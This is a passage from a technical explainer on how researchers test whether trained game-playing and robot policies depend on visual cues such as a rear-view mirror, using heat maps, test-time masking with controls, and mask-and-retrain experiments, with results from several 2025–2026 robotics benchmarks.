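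Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, favour retraining because shuffling one of a trained model's inputs can create impossible combinations. If the inputs include sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate to make predictions for them. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes restricted shuffles.

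Permute-and-relearn, one of the alternatives that Hooker and Mentch describe, shuffles the cue across the training examples and trains a new model on the result. For the racing agent, each training image would get a mirror picture from some other moment. The network would still receive a realistic mirror but could learn nothing useful from it, and its input would keep the same size and general appearance.

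For linear models, Hooker and Mentch show that leaving an input out and permute-and-relearn both give scores proportional to β²Σδ², where β is the input's coefficient in the full model and δ is the part of the input that the other inputs cannot predict. When x₁ and x₂ are identical, δ is always zero. In the noisy example, β is 1 and δ has a variance of 0.5, which matches the retraining loss of 0.5. To avoid misleading scores, they advise removing correlated inputs together before retraining. Without x₁ and x₂, the best remaining policy is a = 0, with an error of 1. The same advice would apply to a mirror and a tree line that both reveal a car's position.

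### What the two results permit one to conclude

Running both tests gives four possible outcomes. In the table, "used" means that masking the cue lowers the trained policy's return, and "needed" means that policies retrained without the cue do worse. These labels assume that the loss is larger than chance variation and isn't caused merely by masked images looking unlike the ones the policy was trained on.

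| | Needed: retraining without the cue costs return | Not needed: retraining without the cue costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Used: masking the trained policy costs return | This policy depends on the cue, and this training procedure does worse without it. Another procedure might manage without it. | This policy depends on a cue that it could have done without. It may fail if the cue changes, and the retrained policy is a possible replacement. |
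| Not used: masking the trained policy costs nothing | A good policy can ignore the cue, since this one does. The cue may have helped during training, or the retraining may have fallen short. | Neither this policy's return nor the outcome of training depends detectably on the cue in the conditions tested. Other good policies may still rely on it. |

The Gran Turismo experiment places the mirror in the "not needed" column, but without test-time masking of the original agents its row is unknown.

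Training can need a cue that the final policy does not use. If π performs just as well with the cue masked, then π∘m is a good policy for masked images, and retraining should have been able to find it or something equally good. If retraining failed to do so, the problem lies in the learning process. For instance, a cue could make early progress easier, and the policy could stop using it as it improves.

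Retraining without the cue can also improve the result, which makes J(π) − J(π_m) negative. This could not happen with ideal training, because a policy can always ignore an extra input. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines the quantity that LOCO estimates as the error of the best possible predictor without an input minus the error of the best possible predictor with it, which is never negative for the same reason. If the improvement is larger than chance would explain, training on full images must have missed a better policy.

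That can happen when training optimises prediction error instead of return. In de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiments, imitators trained with the symbol for the previous action had lower prediction error but also lower return than those trained without it. Whether training needs the cue can therefore depend on the measure, so researchers have to choose one before they run the test.

An improvement after retraining without the cue doesn't prove that the original policy used it, since extra pixels can also slow learning without affecting the final policy's actions. Masking the cue at test time would normally show whether the policy used it, but this test can fail when the original policy performs badly. For example, the driving model that brakes only when the brake light is on never turns the light on, so covering the light would barely lower its performance and the model would seem not to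 use it. Switching the light on artificially would reveal the dependence, because the car would brake for no reason.

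## Finding a cue worth testing

Researchers must choose a cue before they can mask it. A camera image contains many candidates, and retraining without each one would take a new set of training runs every time. Researchers therefore often start from a heat map, as Vasco and colleagues did with the mirror. Heat maps are good for finding candidates, but their numbers measure something narrower than a reader might assume from the bright colours.

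### What the numbers in a heat map mean

The simplest heat maps use gradients. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contains early examples from game-playing agents, and Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, set out the reasoning. Let Q(s, a) be a network's estimate of the future reward if the agent takes action a when the image is s. Close to a particular image s₀, a linear function approximates the estimate:

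Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, with w = ∂Q/∂s at s₀.

Each entry of w is the rate at which the estimate changes when one pixel changes slightly. For a driving policy, the steering angle can replace Q.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to what happens when the cue disappears. Suppose a policy brakes whenever a warning light is more than half lit. When the light is fully on, the gradient is zero, although switching the light off would change the action. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image the game would never show. Researchers can check how accurate a linear estimate of each effect is by comparing it with the result of replacing the network's internal signals, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026)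 does for the language input of VLAs.

Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch instead and measure how much the output changes. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a soft spot that is brightest at the chosen location and fades to zero around it, the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The heat map's value at that location is

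S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u is the list of scores that the policy gives to the possible actions before it converts them into probabilities. The researchers repeat this at every fifth pixel across the frame.

A high S means that blurring the patch changes the scores, but it doesn't establish which action the patch favours or whether the policy would act differently. S can be positive even when the action probabilities stay the same, because adding an equal amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A low S doesn't necessarily mean that the policy ignores the patch. A patch of uniform sky still looks like sky after blurring, and because the method blurs only the current frame, an agent with memory may still have the information from earlier frames.

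Iyer and colleagues mask whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the image with stored templates, paints over it in the background colour, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a),

where s_o is the image without the object. A positive w means that the network expects more reward with the object present, and a negative w means that it expects less. This is easier to interpret than a pixel map, but it concerns the expected reward and not the choice of action. If a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man lowered the value of every move equally, it would have a large negative w, yet the agent would move the same way without it.

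Attention weights come from inside the network. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent that receives the image only through four weighted summaries. For each summary, the agent produces a query vector q, and every image location (i, j) has a key vector k and a value vector v. The weights and the summary are

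Aᵢⱼ = exp(q · kᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(q · k), and answer = Σ Aᵢⱼvᵢⱼ.

The weights in each summary add up to 1, so a weight of 0.3 means the location's value vector makes up 30% of the weighted average. If a location's weight is zero in all four summaries, its value vector cannot affect the action at that step. But the network computes each value vector from a neighbourhood of pixels and from earlier frames, so information about a cue can still reach the agent through a different location. A high weight also doesn't guarantee that later layers use the information in that location's value vector.

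Mott and colleagues acknowledged that their maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story" and tested one of them. They inserted a picture of a fish into frames of the submarine game Seaquest, at a time and place where fish never appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only in the image, so the shot did not remove it, and the agent turned back and fired again. VLAs usually lack this agent's attention bottleneck, and their attention maps are typically made by averaging the attention weights from the action outputs to the image patches, as in *VLA-Trace* (2026).

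### Maps that learn what to hide

Blurring one patch at a time can miss cues that work in combination. VisionMask, which Zuo, Khan and colleagues describe in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), trains a second network to draw the map while the agent stays fixed. For each possible action, the second network outputs a mask with values from 0 to 1. Training pushes the mask to select a small area of the image. The agent should choose the same action when it receives only that area, and the rest of the image should not favor any one action.

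Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on agents for five video games and a driving simulator. When the agents could see only the part of the image that VisionMask selected, they chose their original action in 87.8% to 99.6% of test cases. Blur maps did much worse by this measure, with 16.9% in Super Mario Bros., but they weren't designed to isolate a part of the image sufficient for the decision. The researchers also deleted some highlighted objects. Without a Piranha Plant, Mario jumped right instead of moving left, and without a shark in Seaquest, the agent stopped firing.

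A small sufficient region may not include every cue the policy uses. When two cues are redundant, keeping the area small favours dropping one of them. Requiring the rest of the image to be uninformative counteracts this, but the result depends on how training balances these two objectives.

The map also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros., the researchers restored pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the agent's original action became likely again. VisionMask scored 67.5% when it filled hidden areas with the game's background and 51.7% when it filled them with black.

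### Turning a bright region into a claim

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used heat maps to explain agents that play Atari games. It found 46 claims based on heat maps in 11 of the 90 papers surveyed. In all 46, researchers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental support.

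Some of the claims would be hard to refute by any experiment. One, for instance, was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues propose a template that forces a claim to be more specific:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

Because the mirror is salient, one could hypothesise that the racing agent has learned to recognise its place on the circuit from it, and so brakes at the right point before each bend. Testing could disprove this, because the hypothesis predicts that the braking points will move if the mirror shows a different stretch of track.

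Testing such a claim requires changing something, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. In the table, "game state" means the underlying situation, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, that the game uses to draw the picture.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise to the image |
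| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes unintentionally | Moving the agent to a new position |

Most heat maps rely on distorting the picture. Blacking out a mirror is also a distortion, because it changes the picture while the car and the track stay where they were. To avoid giving the network unfamiliar pictures, Atrey and colleagues tested three claims using ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games. ToyBox lets experimenters change the game state directly, and the game then draws a normal picture of the new situation.

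The best-known claim is that agents playing Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to identify tunnels through the wall and aim at them. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side and send the ball through it, and the tunnel then appears bright on the heat map. If the claim is right, the bright region should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in another test also moved the ball and paddle. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right, and mirror-image scenes did not produce mirror-image maps. The agent's response therefore depended on where the tunnel was. The agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in the usual place, since the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

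The second claim came from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score to track how far it had got along a memorized route. The researchers reset the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the four alterations, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was only 0.041 to 0.274.

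The paper's main text describes these correlations as insignificant for all but one alteration, but its appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. The relationship was weak but perhaps not absent. Even the small p-values are hard to interpret, because successive steps of a game are not independent. The drop in reward is more informative, and is good evidence that the agent used the score. The heat map had therefore highlighted a genuine cue, although its brightness gave little indication of how much damage a misleading score would do.

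The last claim was that Amidar enemies become salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to notice and avoid nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency showed no consistent relationship with distance for the five enemies, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on it. In ordinary play, blur maps showed a modest tendency for nearer enemies to be brighter, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. A viewer could easily have taken this as confirmation, but the tendency mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves.

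### The case for heat maps

Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploration but not for explanation. The best evidence that they are useful comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut. They added "hint pixels" at the top of Atari frames to show an expert agent's most probable action, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents trained with random hints instead. All the agents reached or exceeded human scores. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

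The maps also helped people without expertise. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent was 35.5% without heat maps and 58.1% with them. The test was favourable because the shortcut was a few isolated pixels that encoded the whole answer. A natural cue that overlaps with useful parts of the scene would probably be harder to spot. Still, the maps revealed a dependence that was not apparent from the agents' ordinary play.

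Heat maps have also helped with agents that play badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to follow the appearance of corridors, which changes as the player eats the dots, and to ignore the ghosts and the player's icon. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward, and they noticed that there was no penalty for being caught by a ghost. In Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car, and the researchers guessed that the agent was using the mountains to navigate. They did not test this guess, but it is specific enough to test by masking.

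One claim in Atrey and colleagues' survey comes from Zahavy and colleagues, who saw that the score was salient in several games, suspected that agents were overfitting to it, and suggested testing this by training an agent without the score pixels. A heat map used this way only has to include the real cue among those it suggests testing. Testing a wrong cue wastes an experiment but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. However, a cue that the map misses may never be tested.

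### Attention and decodable information in robot policies

Researchers still sometimes treat heat maps as results. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as making maps for one agent in a few situations and interpreting them by eye. In *WorldGuide* (2026), the attention maps give little weight to wall tiles and countertops, and the paper presents this as a demonstration of the robot policy's "strong immunity" to distractors. The maps make that a reasonable hypothesis, but changing the tiles and measuring the success rate would be a much better test.

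Linear probes are another source of evidence, but a policy doesn't always use the information they can decode, as Gerigk and colleagues found. A linear probe is a simple model that tries to predict some fact, such as which object the instruction names, from a network's internal signals. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within the robot's reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Yet in both of the policies they probed, a linear probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

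In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce. Attention from the instruction's object words stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked it up. In this case the attention map matched the robot's behaviour better than the probe did, but the researchers do not claim that the attention caused the error.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports that robots tend to succeed more often on instructions whose target a probe can identify more accurately, but it also does not claim that this relationship is causal. To find out whether a policy uses the decoded information, researchers have to interfere with it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) does this by removing the probe's direction from the network's internal signals.

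### Finding suspects without a heat map

Many cues worth testing are visible in the image, so a good start is to list everything on the screen that changes with progress through the task. A policy can use such a cue to determine which step of a memorized sequence comes next. Examples include scores, timers, lap counters, the scoreboard in Sonic the Hedgehog and the half-eaten corridors of Ms. Pac-Man. Enduro has less obvious ones. The colours of its sky and mountains change with the time of day, and flags appear once the player has met the day's target. Atrey and colleagues list the claims of one group that believed its agent used both the colours and the flags.

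Overlays and fixed landmarks are also candidate cues. An overlay such as a mirror or a dashboard always occupies the same pixels, so a network can easily find it and an experimenter can easily cover it. A skyline, a wall or a fixed camera angle can identify the layout. Any display that responds to the agent's own actions, such as a brake light, is also suspect. The list of candidates should come from the image the network actually receives.

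An experimenter can shorten the list by applying the leave-one-covariate-in test to each candidate cue to see how well it predicts the right action. A cue that doesn't help predict the action, even in combination with the others, is probably not worth testing. Priority should go to cues that predict it well, have no role in the task and are likely to change when the policy goes into use.

Comparing successes with failures can reveal cues that nobody thought to list. If a robot fails mostly under one kind of lighting or against one background, that feature becomes a candidate for testing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, combine this comparison with a heat map. They blur random sets of image patches, measure how much the predicted action changes each time, and attribute that change to the blurred patches. They then calculate what share of the most important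 patches lies in irrelevant areas, such as the background or unrelated objects.

Across 41 simulated tasks, that share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate of the VLA π0.5. In one cup-stacking task, the policy depended more on background, texture and shadows in failed trials, and more on the cups and the robot's gripper in successful ones. The correlation doesn't prove that the irrelevant areas caused the failures. Of the 41 tasks, 23 were absent from the robot's fine-tuning, and unfamiliarity could both lower success and scatter the policy's sensitivity across the image. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation with five different cut-offs for the most important patches, and −0.77 was the strongest result. Comparing failed and successful trials can still narrow the search to a particular background or shadow, which an experimenter can then mask or change.

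## Masking the cue in a trained policy

Once a heat map or a pattern of failures has suggested a cue, the easiest experiment is to hide that cue from the existing policy. Test-time masking requires only more test episodes, and it measures the loss J(π) − J(π∘m). The rear-view mirror is a convenient example, although Vasco and colleagues did not run this test on it. The experimenter has to decide which pixels to cover, what to replace them with, and which control edits to run for comparison.

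### Covering the cue in every frame

A mirror or a scoreboard always occupies the same pixels, so one rectangle can cover it. A moving object needs a new mask for each frame. A simulator can supply these masks because it records which object each pixel belongs to, and *VLA-Trace* applied such masks in every camera view its robot policies received. With a real camera, software has to find the object. *ReDOA* (Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro, 2026) edited printed markers out of pictures of a box that a robot was turning. Its program detects the markers, outlines the box with a segmentation model, and changes only the pixels inside both regions, so a robot arm passing in front of a marker stays intact.

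The mask has to cover every copy of the cue, which may also appear in a second camera or as a shadow. But a larger mask is more likely to hide something else that matters. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), a study of image classifiers, repeated its analysis with masks enlarged by one, two and four cells of the network's internal grid to check how much the results depended on mask size.

The outline of a mask can also leak information. A black patch that follows a gripper still shows the policy where the gripper is. To hide the position too, an experimenter can cover the whole area where the gripper moves, or use a fill that blends into the surroundings.

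It is best to check the edited images before looking at any results. Wang and Lu measured how much their edits changed pixels outside the mask. Where they could swap image layers directly, they allowed an average change of at most 1/255 of the brightness range. They also inspected 100 random image pairs for each editing method, and revised the method if more than 5% had faults such as a visible seam or a still recognisable cue.

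The policy then runs full episodes with every frame masked. These should use the same starting positions and random seeds as the unmasked episodes, so that neither condition gets easier starts by chance. It also helps to compare the policy's actions on recorded frames with and without the mask, because a cue can affect the actions without affecting the return.

### What to put in its place

No fill removes a cue without adding something of its own.

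| Fill | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Colour and texture | The outline of the mask, and a dark shape that may never have appeared in training |
| Mean colour of the training images or the surroundings | Colour and texture, and much of the outline if the match is good | A flat patch without shading or shadows |
| Blur | Fine detail, such as text and sharp edges | Average colour, brightness and rough position |
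| Mosaic | Fine detail | Coarse shape and position, and artificial edges between the blocks |
| Inpainting, in which a generative model paints in a plausible background | The whole object, if it works | Invented content, which may change from frame to frame |
| The same region from another episode | The link between the cue and the current situation | A realistic cue that may be wrong |

Inpainting gives the most natural picture of a scene without the cue, but the results need checking. Wang and Lu used it to erase dogs from photorealistic synthetic images. They generated three versions of each background, ran an object detector on them, and kept the version with the least sign of a dog or other animal. They discarded the image if even that version reached a detection confidence of 0.20. In a policy test, inpainting could also cause flicker between frames, and a policy that takes several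 frames as input may respond to it as movement.

A region from another episode always looks realistic, and for the mirror it is easy to make by pasting in what the mirror showed elsewhere on the circuit. The resulting drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the policy may be misled as well as deprived of information. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs the camera images of six robot models in simulation, allows a rough comparison for whole cameras. In one set of tests, the third-person camera sent delayed, frozen or replayed pictures. In another, the researchers removed that camera's view or replaced it with a constant image or a copy of the wrist camera's view. For π0.5, success was 21.35% with the outdated pictures and 43.25% without the camera. The other two VLAs also did worse with outdated pictures, but the three world-action models, which predict how the scene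 will develop as well as choose actions, did better with outdated pictures than without the camera. A realistic fill can do more or less damage than a missing view, depending on the policy.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar picture

The main objection to test-time masking is that performance may drop because the edited picture looks unlike anything in training. A policy that never used the mirror might still steer badly when a black bar appears across the top of its view. If the policy instead does just as well with the mask, the unfamiliar picture evidently did little harm, and the remaining doubts are whether the fill still revealed the cue and whether the policy could get the same information elsewhere.

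Wang and Lu provide a good model for the controls. One of their datasets consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the background is the cue. To remove it, they replace a land background with water, or the reverse. They then take part of the network's internal representation of the edited picture, put it into the network's processing of the original, and measure how much of the cue's effect this undoes. They compare the result with several controls:

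- A sham edit uses the same editing process on the same region but keeps the cue. One land background replaces another.
- An equal-sized replacement just outside the cue tests whether nearby context has the same effect.
- Equal-sized replacements at five random places, averaged, test whether any disturbance of that size would do.
- A second way of removing the cue, with a background chosen at random, tests whether the result depends on the first.

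The sham edits and random regions did not reproduce the pattern that Wang and Lu found for the cue itself. Neighbouring regions partly reproduced it, as expected when adjacent parts of a network share information. The two ways of removing the cue gave similar results, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 2,312 images on the main measurement, the depth in the network at which a local replacement stops undoing the cue's effect.

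These controls carry over to a policy with little change. Wang and Lu divide the effect of each control by the effect of removing the true cue. For a control edit r, the equivalent ratio is

R = [J(π) − J(π∘r)] / [J(π) − J(π∘m)].

If masking the mirror lowers the success rate by 40 points and a sham edit lowers it by 4, R is 0.1 and most of the loss is specific to the cue. If the sham edit instead lowers it by 35 points, R is 0.875 and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the policy uses the mirror. The ratio is meaningless when the denominator is close to zero, so Wang and Lu analysed only images in which removing the cue had a clear effect on the classifier's output.

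A sham edit for the mirror could replace its image with one recorded at the same point on another lap. The pixels would be different but would still show where the car was on the track. If the agent drove normally with this edit but badly with a mirror image from a different bend, it would probably be using the mirror to locate itself. If it also drove badly with the sham edit, it might be using the mirror to judge its distance from the road edges, which differs between laps.

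A sham edit only partly answers the objection, because a picture with some mirror in it is more familiar than a picture with none. Masks of equal size elsewhere in the picture help, but the result depends on what they cover, since a bar across the horizon hides much more information than a bar across the sky. Vasco and colleagues blacked out random pixels, which served as a rough control of this kind for the pixels that their heat map highlighted.

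Masking can hurt a policy by making the picture unfamiliar as well as by removing the cue, so a last check is to compare several fills. Black, mean colour and inpainting make a picture unfamiliar in different ways, so if performance drops by a similar amount with all of them, the missing cue is the more likely cause. If the drop varies between fills, the differences can show which property of the cue the policy depends on.

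### What robot policies lose when parts of the scene disappear

*VLA-Trace* shows how large these disagreements can be. It masked different parts of the image in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives the drop in success rate for three VLAs, in percentage points, averaged over four groups of tasks. Without masks, π0.5 succeeded in 86.6% of episodes, OpenVLA in 69.5%, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version fine-tuned differently, in 96.2%.

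| Region hidden | Fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | Background colour | 76.45 | 47.75 | 60.25 |
| Target object | Black | 45.85 | 16.33 | 47.30 |
| Target object | Mosaic | 29.15 | 13.92 | 18.45 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 52.90 | 52.33 | 3.10 |
| Gripper | Black | 6.70 | 8.67 | 1.60 |
| Gripper | Mosaic | 12.45 | 34.50 | −0.40 |
| Robot except gripper | Background colour | 6.95 | 46.50 | 4.95 |
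| Robot except gripper | Black | 4.85 | 47.83 | 4.35 |
| Robot except gripper | Mosaic | 2.50 | 39.58 | 1.80 |
| Background | Black | 25.25 | 30.00 | 27.05 |
| Background | Mosaic | 7.75 | 2.83 | 4.85 |

In the LIBERO-Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 97.4% of episodes with a black gripper and in 3.2% with a gripper painted in the background colour. Both fills remove the gripper's texture, but the black one leaves a moving silhouette. π0.5 therefore probably relies on seeing where its gripper is, and much less on what the gripper looks like. The version tested did not receive the robot's joint positions in its prompt, so it had little other information about the gripper's position. An experimenter who had used only black would have wrongly concluded that π0.5 hardly needs to see the gripper.

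The protocol includes no sham edits and no equal-sized masks in random places, but masking everything on the robot except the gripper can serve as a partial control. π0.5 lost only 6.95 points when those parts were painted in the background colour, so that fill does not always cause a large drop. The comparison is less helpful for OpenVLA, which lost 46.50 points when those parts were masked and 52.33 when the gripper was. OpenVLA may need to see both, or it may fail whenever the robot looks incomplete. It lost at least 66 points with every fill when the entire robot was masked, which left it almost unable to do the tasks.

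*VLA-Trace* interprets the losses from masking the background as evidence that policies exploit the layout of the scene. That is possible, but a black background changes most of the picture, and the loss was much smaller with a mosaic. A mosaic preserves the coarse layout and also looks less strange, so the comparison can't show whether the larger loss came from removing the layout or from the strangeness of the image. A sham edit that changed the surface and wall textures but kept the layout could separate these explanations.

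### Remembered positions

*LIBERO-VPro* (September 2026) tested three VLAs and three world-action models on 40 LIBERO tasks. Surprisingly, masking the target object lowered success by only 3.8 to 12.3 points. Masking the places where the robot interacts with objects (the gripper, its contact with the object and the contact area for placement) lowered it by 20.9 to 80.8 points. Of these, masking the gripper lowered success the most in all six models.

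According to the benchmark, the policies can pick up objects they cannot see because they have learned where objects usually are. Another of its experiments supports this. When a different object stood in the target's usual position, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2% to 22.25%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.0% to 4.25%. Distractors that resembled the target in category, colour, shape or affordance (what one can do with it) but did not take its place lowered π0.5's success rate by at most 9 points. The target had also moved, so some failures could reflect difficulty in reaching an unfamiliar place. But the robots were also much more likely to touch only the distractor, which suggests that they were going to the target's usual position.

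The pattern also appeared on a real robot arm. When the target was moved nearby and another object was put in its old place, π0.5's successes in ten trials fell from ten to one on a pick-and-place task and from ten to zero on a box-moving task.

A small loss from masking is therefore a good sign only if the cue is irrelevant to the task. Masking the mirror with little loss would suggest that the policy doesn't depend on it. When the masked cue is the target object, a small loss suggests that the policy relies too little on something it should use, and that it succeeds because the test layout matches the training layout.

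Some of the two studies' results differ sharply, however. Hiding the target lowered π0.5's success rate by at least 29 points in *VLA-Trace* but by only 3.8 in *LIBERO-VPro*. Hiding the gripper lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by at most 3.1 points in *VLA-Trace*, whereas masking the interaction areas lowered it by 80.8 in *LIBERO-VPro*. The designs explain at least part of the first difference. *LIBERO-VPro* averages over masks that cover 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the target, and its schedules leave the target visible at some stages of the task, so a policy could often see part of the object or see it at a useful moment. *VLA-Trace* covered the target completely, and π0.5 never succeeded on the longest tasks when the mask was filled with the background colour. Remembered positions may be enough to bring the gripper roughly to the right place but not to complete the grasp.

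The second difference is harder to explain because *LIBERO-VPro* does not state which fill it used, and the fill alone can change a loss by more than 40 points, as π0.5's results with the black gripper show. The evidence that policies rely on remembered positions is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of which objects they need to see, because it also includes the experiments with displaced objects.

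### Taking the cue out of the real scene

An experimenter can sometimes remove the cue from the scene instead of editing the image. This leaves no mask edge, keeps shadows and reflections correct, and ensures that every camera shows the same scene. *ReDOA*, from October 2026, includes a small experiment of this kind. Kajitsuka and colleagues first trained, in simulation, a policy that needed the exact pose of a box. To run it on a real robot, they stuck printed markers on the box and measured its pose from them. They then used the recorded images and actions to train a second policy, which acts from a camera image and the robot's joint angles. This second policy was meant to work with a box that had no markers.

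The researchers trained three networks on the unedited images and gave each one ten trials per condition. These networks succeeded in 73.3% of trials (22 of 30) with the markers on the box and 53.3% (16 of 30) with the markers off. Another three networks, trained on images in which the box's colour covered the markers, succeeded in 70.0% of trials (21 of 30) on the box without markers.

Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in appearance between training and use. The policies might also have been using the markers, whose sharp, regular pattern is a good guide to the box's angle. Physically removing the markers avoids editing artefacts, but a plain box is still unfamiliar to a network trained only on boxes with markers. A sham version would put a different printed pattern in the same place, which would change the appearance but still show the angle. The drop was six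 trials in 30, which could plausibly be chance.

The 70.0% result comes from different networks, so it doesn't show whether the first policies used the markers. It does suggest that a policy can learn the task without them, even though the edit left slight colour differences and erased shadows on the box.

### Errors that build up over an episode

A policy's mistakes affect what it sees next, so a small effect on each action can become a large drop in success rate over an episode. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each step, and a mask raises this to 0.5%. Over 50 steps, the success rate falls from 95% to 78%. Over 300 steps, it falls from 74% to 22%. The drop is three times as large in the longer task, even though the mask has the same effect at each step.

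Some of the published results fit this pattern. With a black gripper, π0.5 lost 22.4 points on LIBERO-10, whose tasks typically have two stages. On the other three groups, its results ranged from a 1.8-point gain to a 5.2-point loss. *LIBERO-VPro* shows more directly that errors build up in LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future camera images. When the model was given one real image at the start and its own predictions after that, success fell from 98% to 22% on the long tasks, but only from 97% to 81% on one group of shorter ones.

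Performance losses from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable as measures of reliance on the cue. The later part of a failed episode is also poor evidence about the cue, because by then the policy may be in a situation it never met in training. It helps to record when the masked and unmasked episodes first diverge, or to apply the mask only for a short period. *LIBERO-VPro* corrupted whole frames for short periods. Corruption during the grasp had relatively little effect. It did more harm when the robot was reaching for the object, carrying it or preparing to place it, although the amount of harm varied between models.

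### Policies that remember the cue

If a mask starts partway through an episode, the cue may still influence the policy's actions. The racing agent that Lee and colleagues trained for traffic has a recurrent memory, so it could keep using information from before the mask appeared. Policies that receive several recent frames at once can do the same for a short time. Many robot policies also plan several actions from one image, and the robot may finish that plan after the cue is masked.

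The experimenter should therefore reset the policy's memory and mask every frame from the start. This worsens the distribution shift, because the memory is built entirely from unfamiliar images, so the sham edits must also run for the whole episode. It can also help to compare early and late masks. If masking harms performance when it starts at the first frame but not when it starts ten seconds in, the policy probably needs the cue only at the beginning. After that, it may remember the cue, or it may no longer need to, because the position of a gripper already above the mug indicates where the mug was, even if the policy has no memory.

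Wang and Lu describe a different kind of persistence, which occurs within a single pass through a classifier and doesn't involve memory between frames. In 86.2% to 93.1% of the cases they analysed, replacing the internal signals at the cue's original location no longer undid most of the cue's effect past a certain depth, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue had influenced signals elsewhere. This is a good reason to mask the image itself and not a late layer of the network.

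## Masking the cue and training again

The main problem with test-time masking is that the edited images differ from those the policy was trained on. Mask-and-retrain avoids this by covering the cue in every training image as well as every test image, so the new policy is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. This takes more compute because each condition needs its own training runs.

### Remove and retrain

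The clearest evidence of how much retraining matters comes from image classification. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps identify the pixels that matter. Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), uses a heat map to rank the pixels of every image, replaces the top-ranked fraction with the average colour in both the training and the test images, and trains a new network from random starting weights. If the ranking is good, the new network's accuracy should fall steeply. They trained five networks for each condition and compared each heat map with a random ranking of the pixels.

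On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network was 76.68% accurate with clean images. When the researchers used the random ranking to replace 90% of the pixels and did not retrain, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced in the same way reached 63.53%, so retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost percentage points.

Much of the original drop probably came from the strangeness of the images, but some of it may have had another cause. The first network could have relied on pixels whose information was also available in the remaining 10%, and retraining would recover that loss too. An artificial dataset in the same paper shows how this can happen. Each example has sixteen inputs,

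x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the task is to say whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four inputs contain any trace of z. The noise η affects all sixteen, and ε is a little extra noise in each. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative inputs first. The accuracy of a linear model that they had already fitted fell quickly, while refitted models lost nothing until the informative inputs began to disappear.

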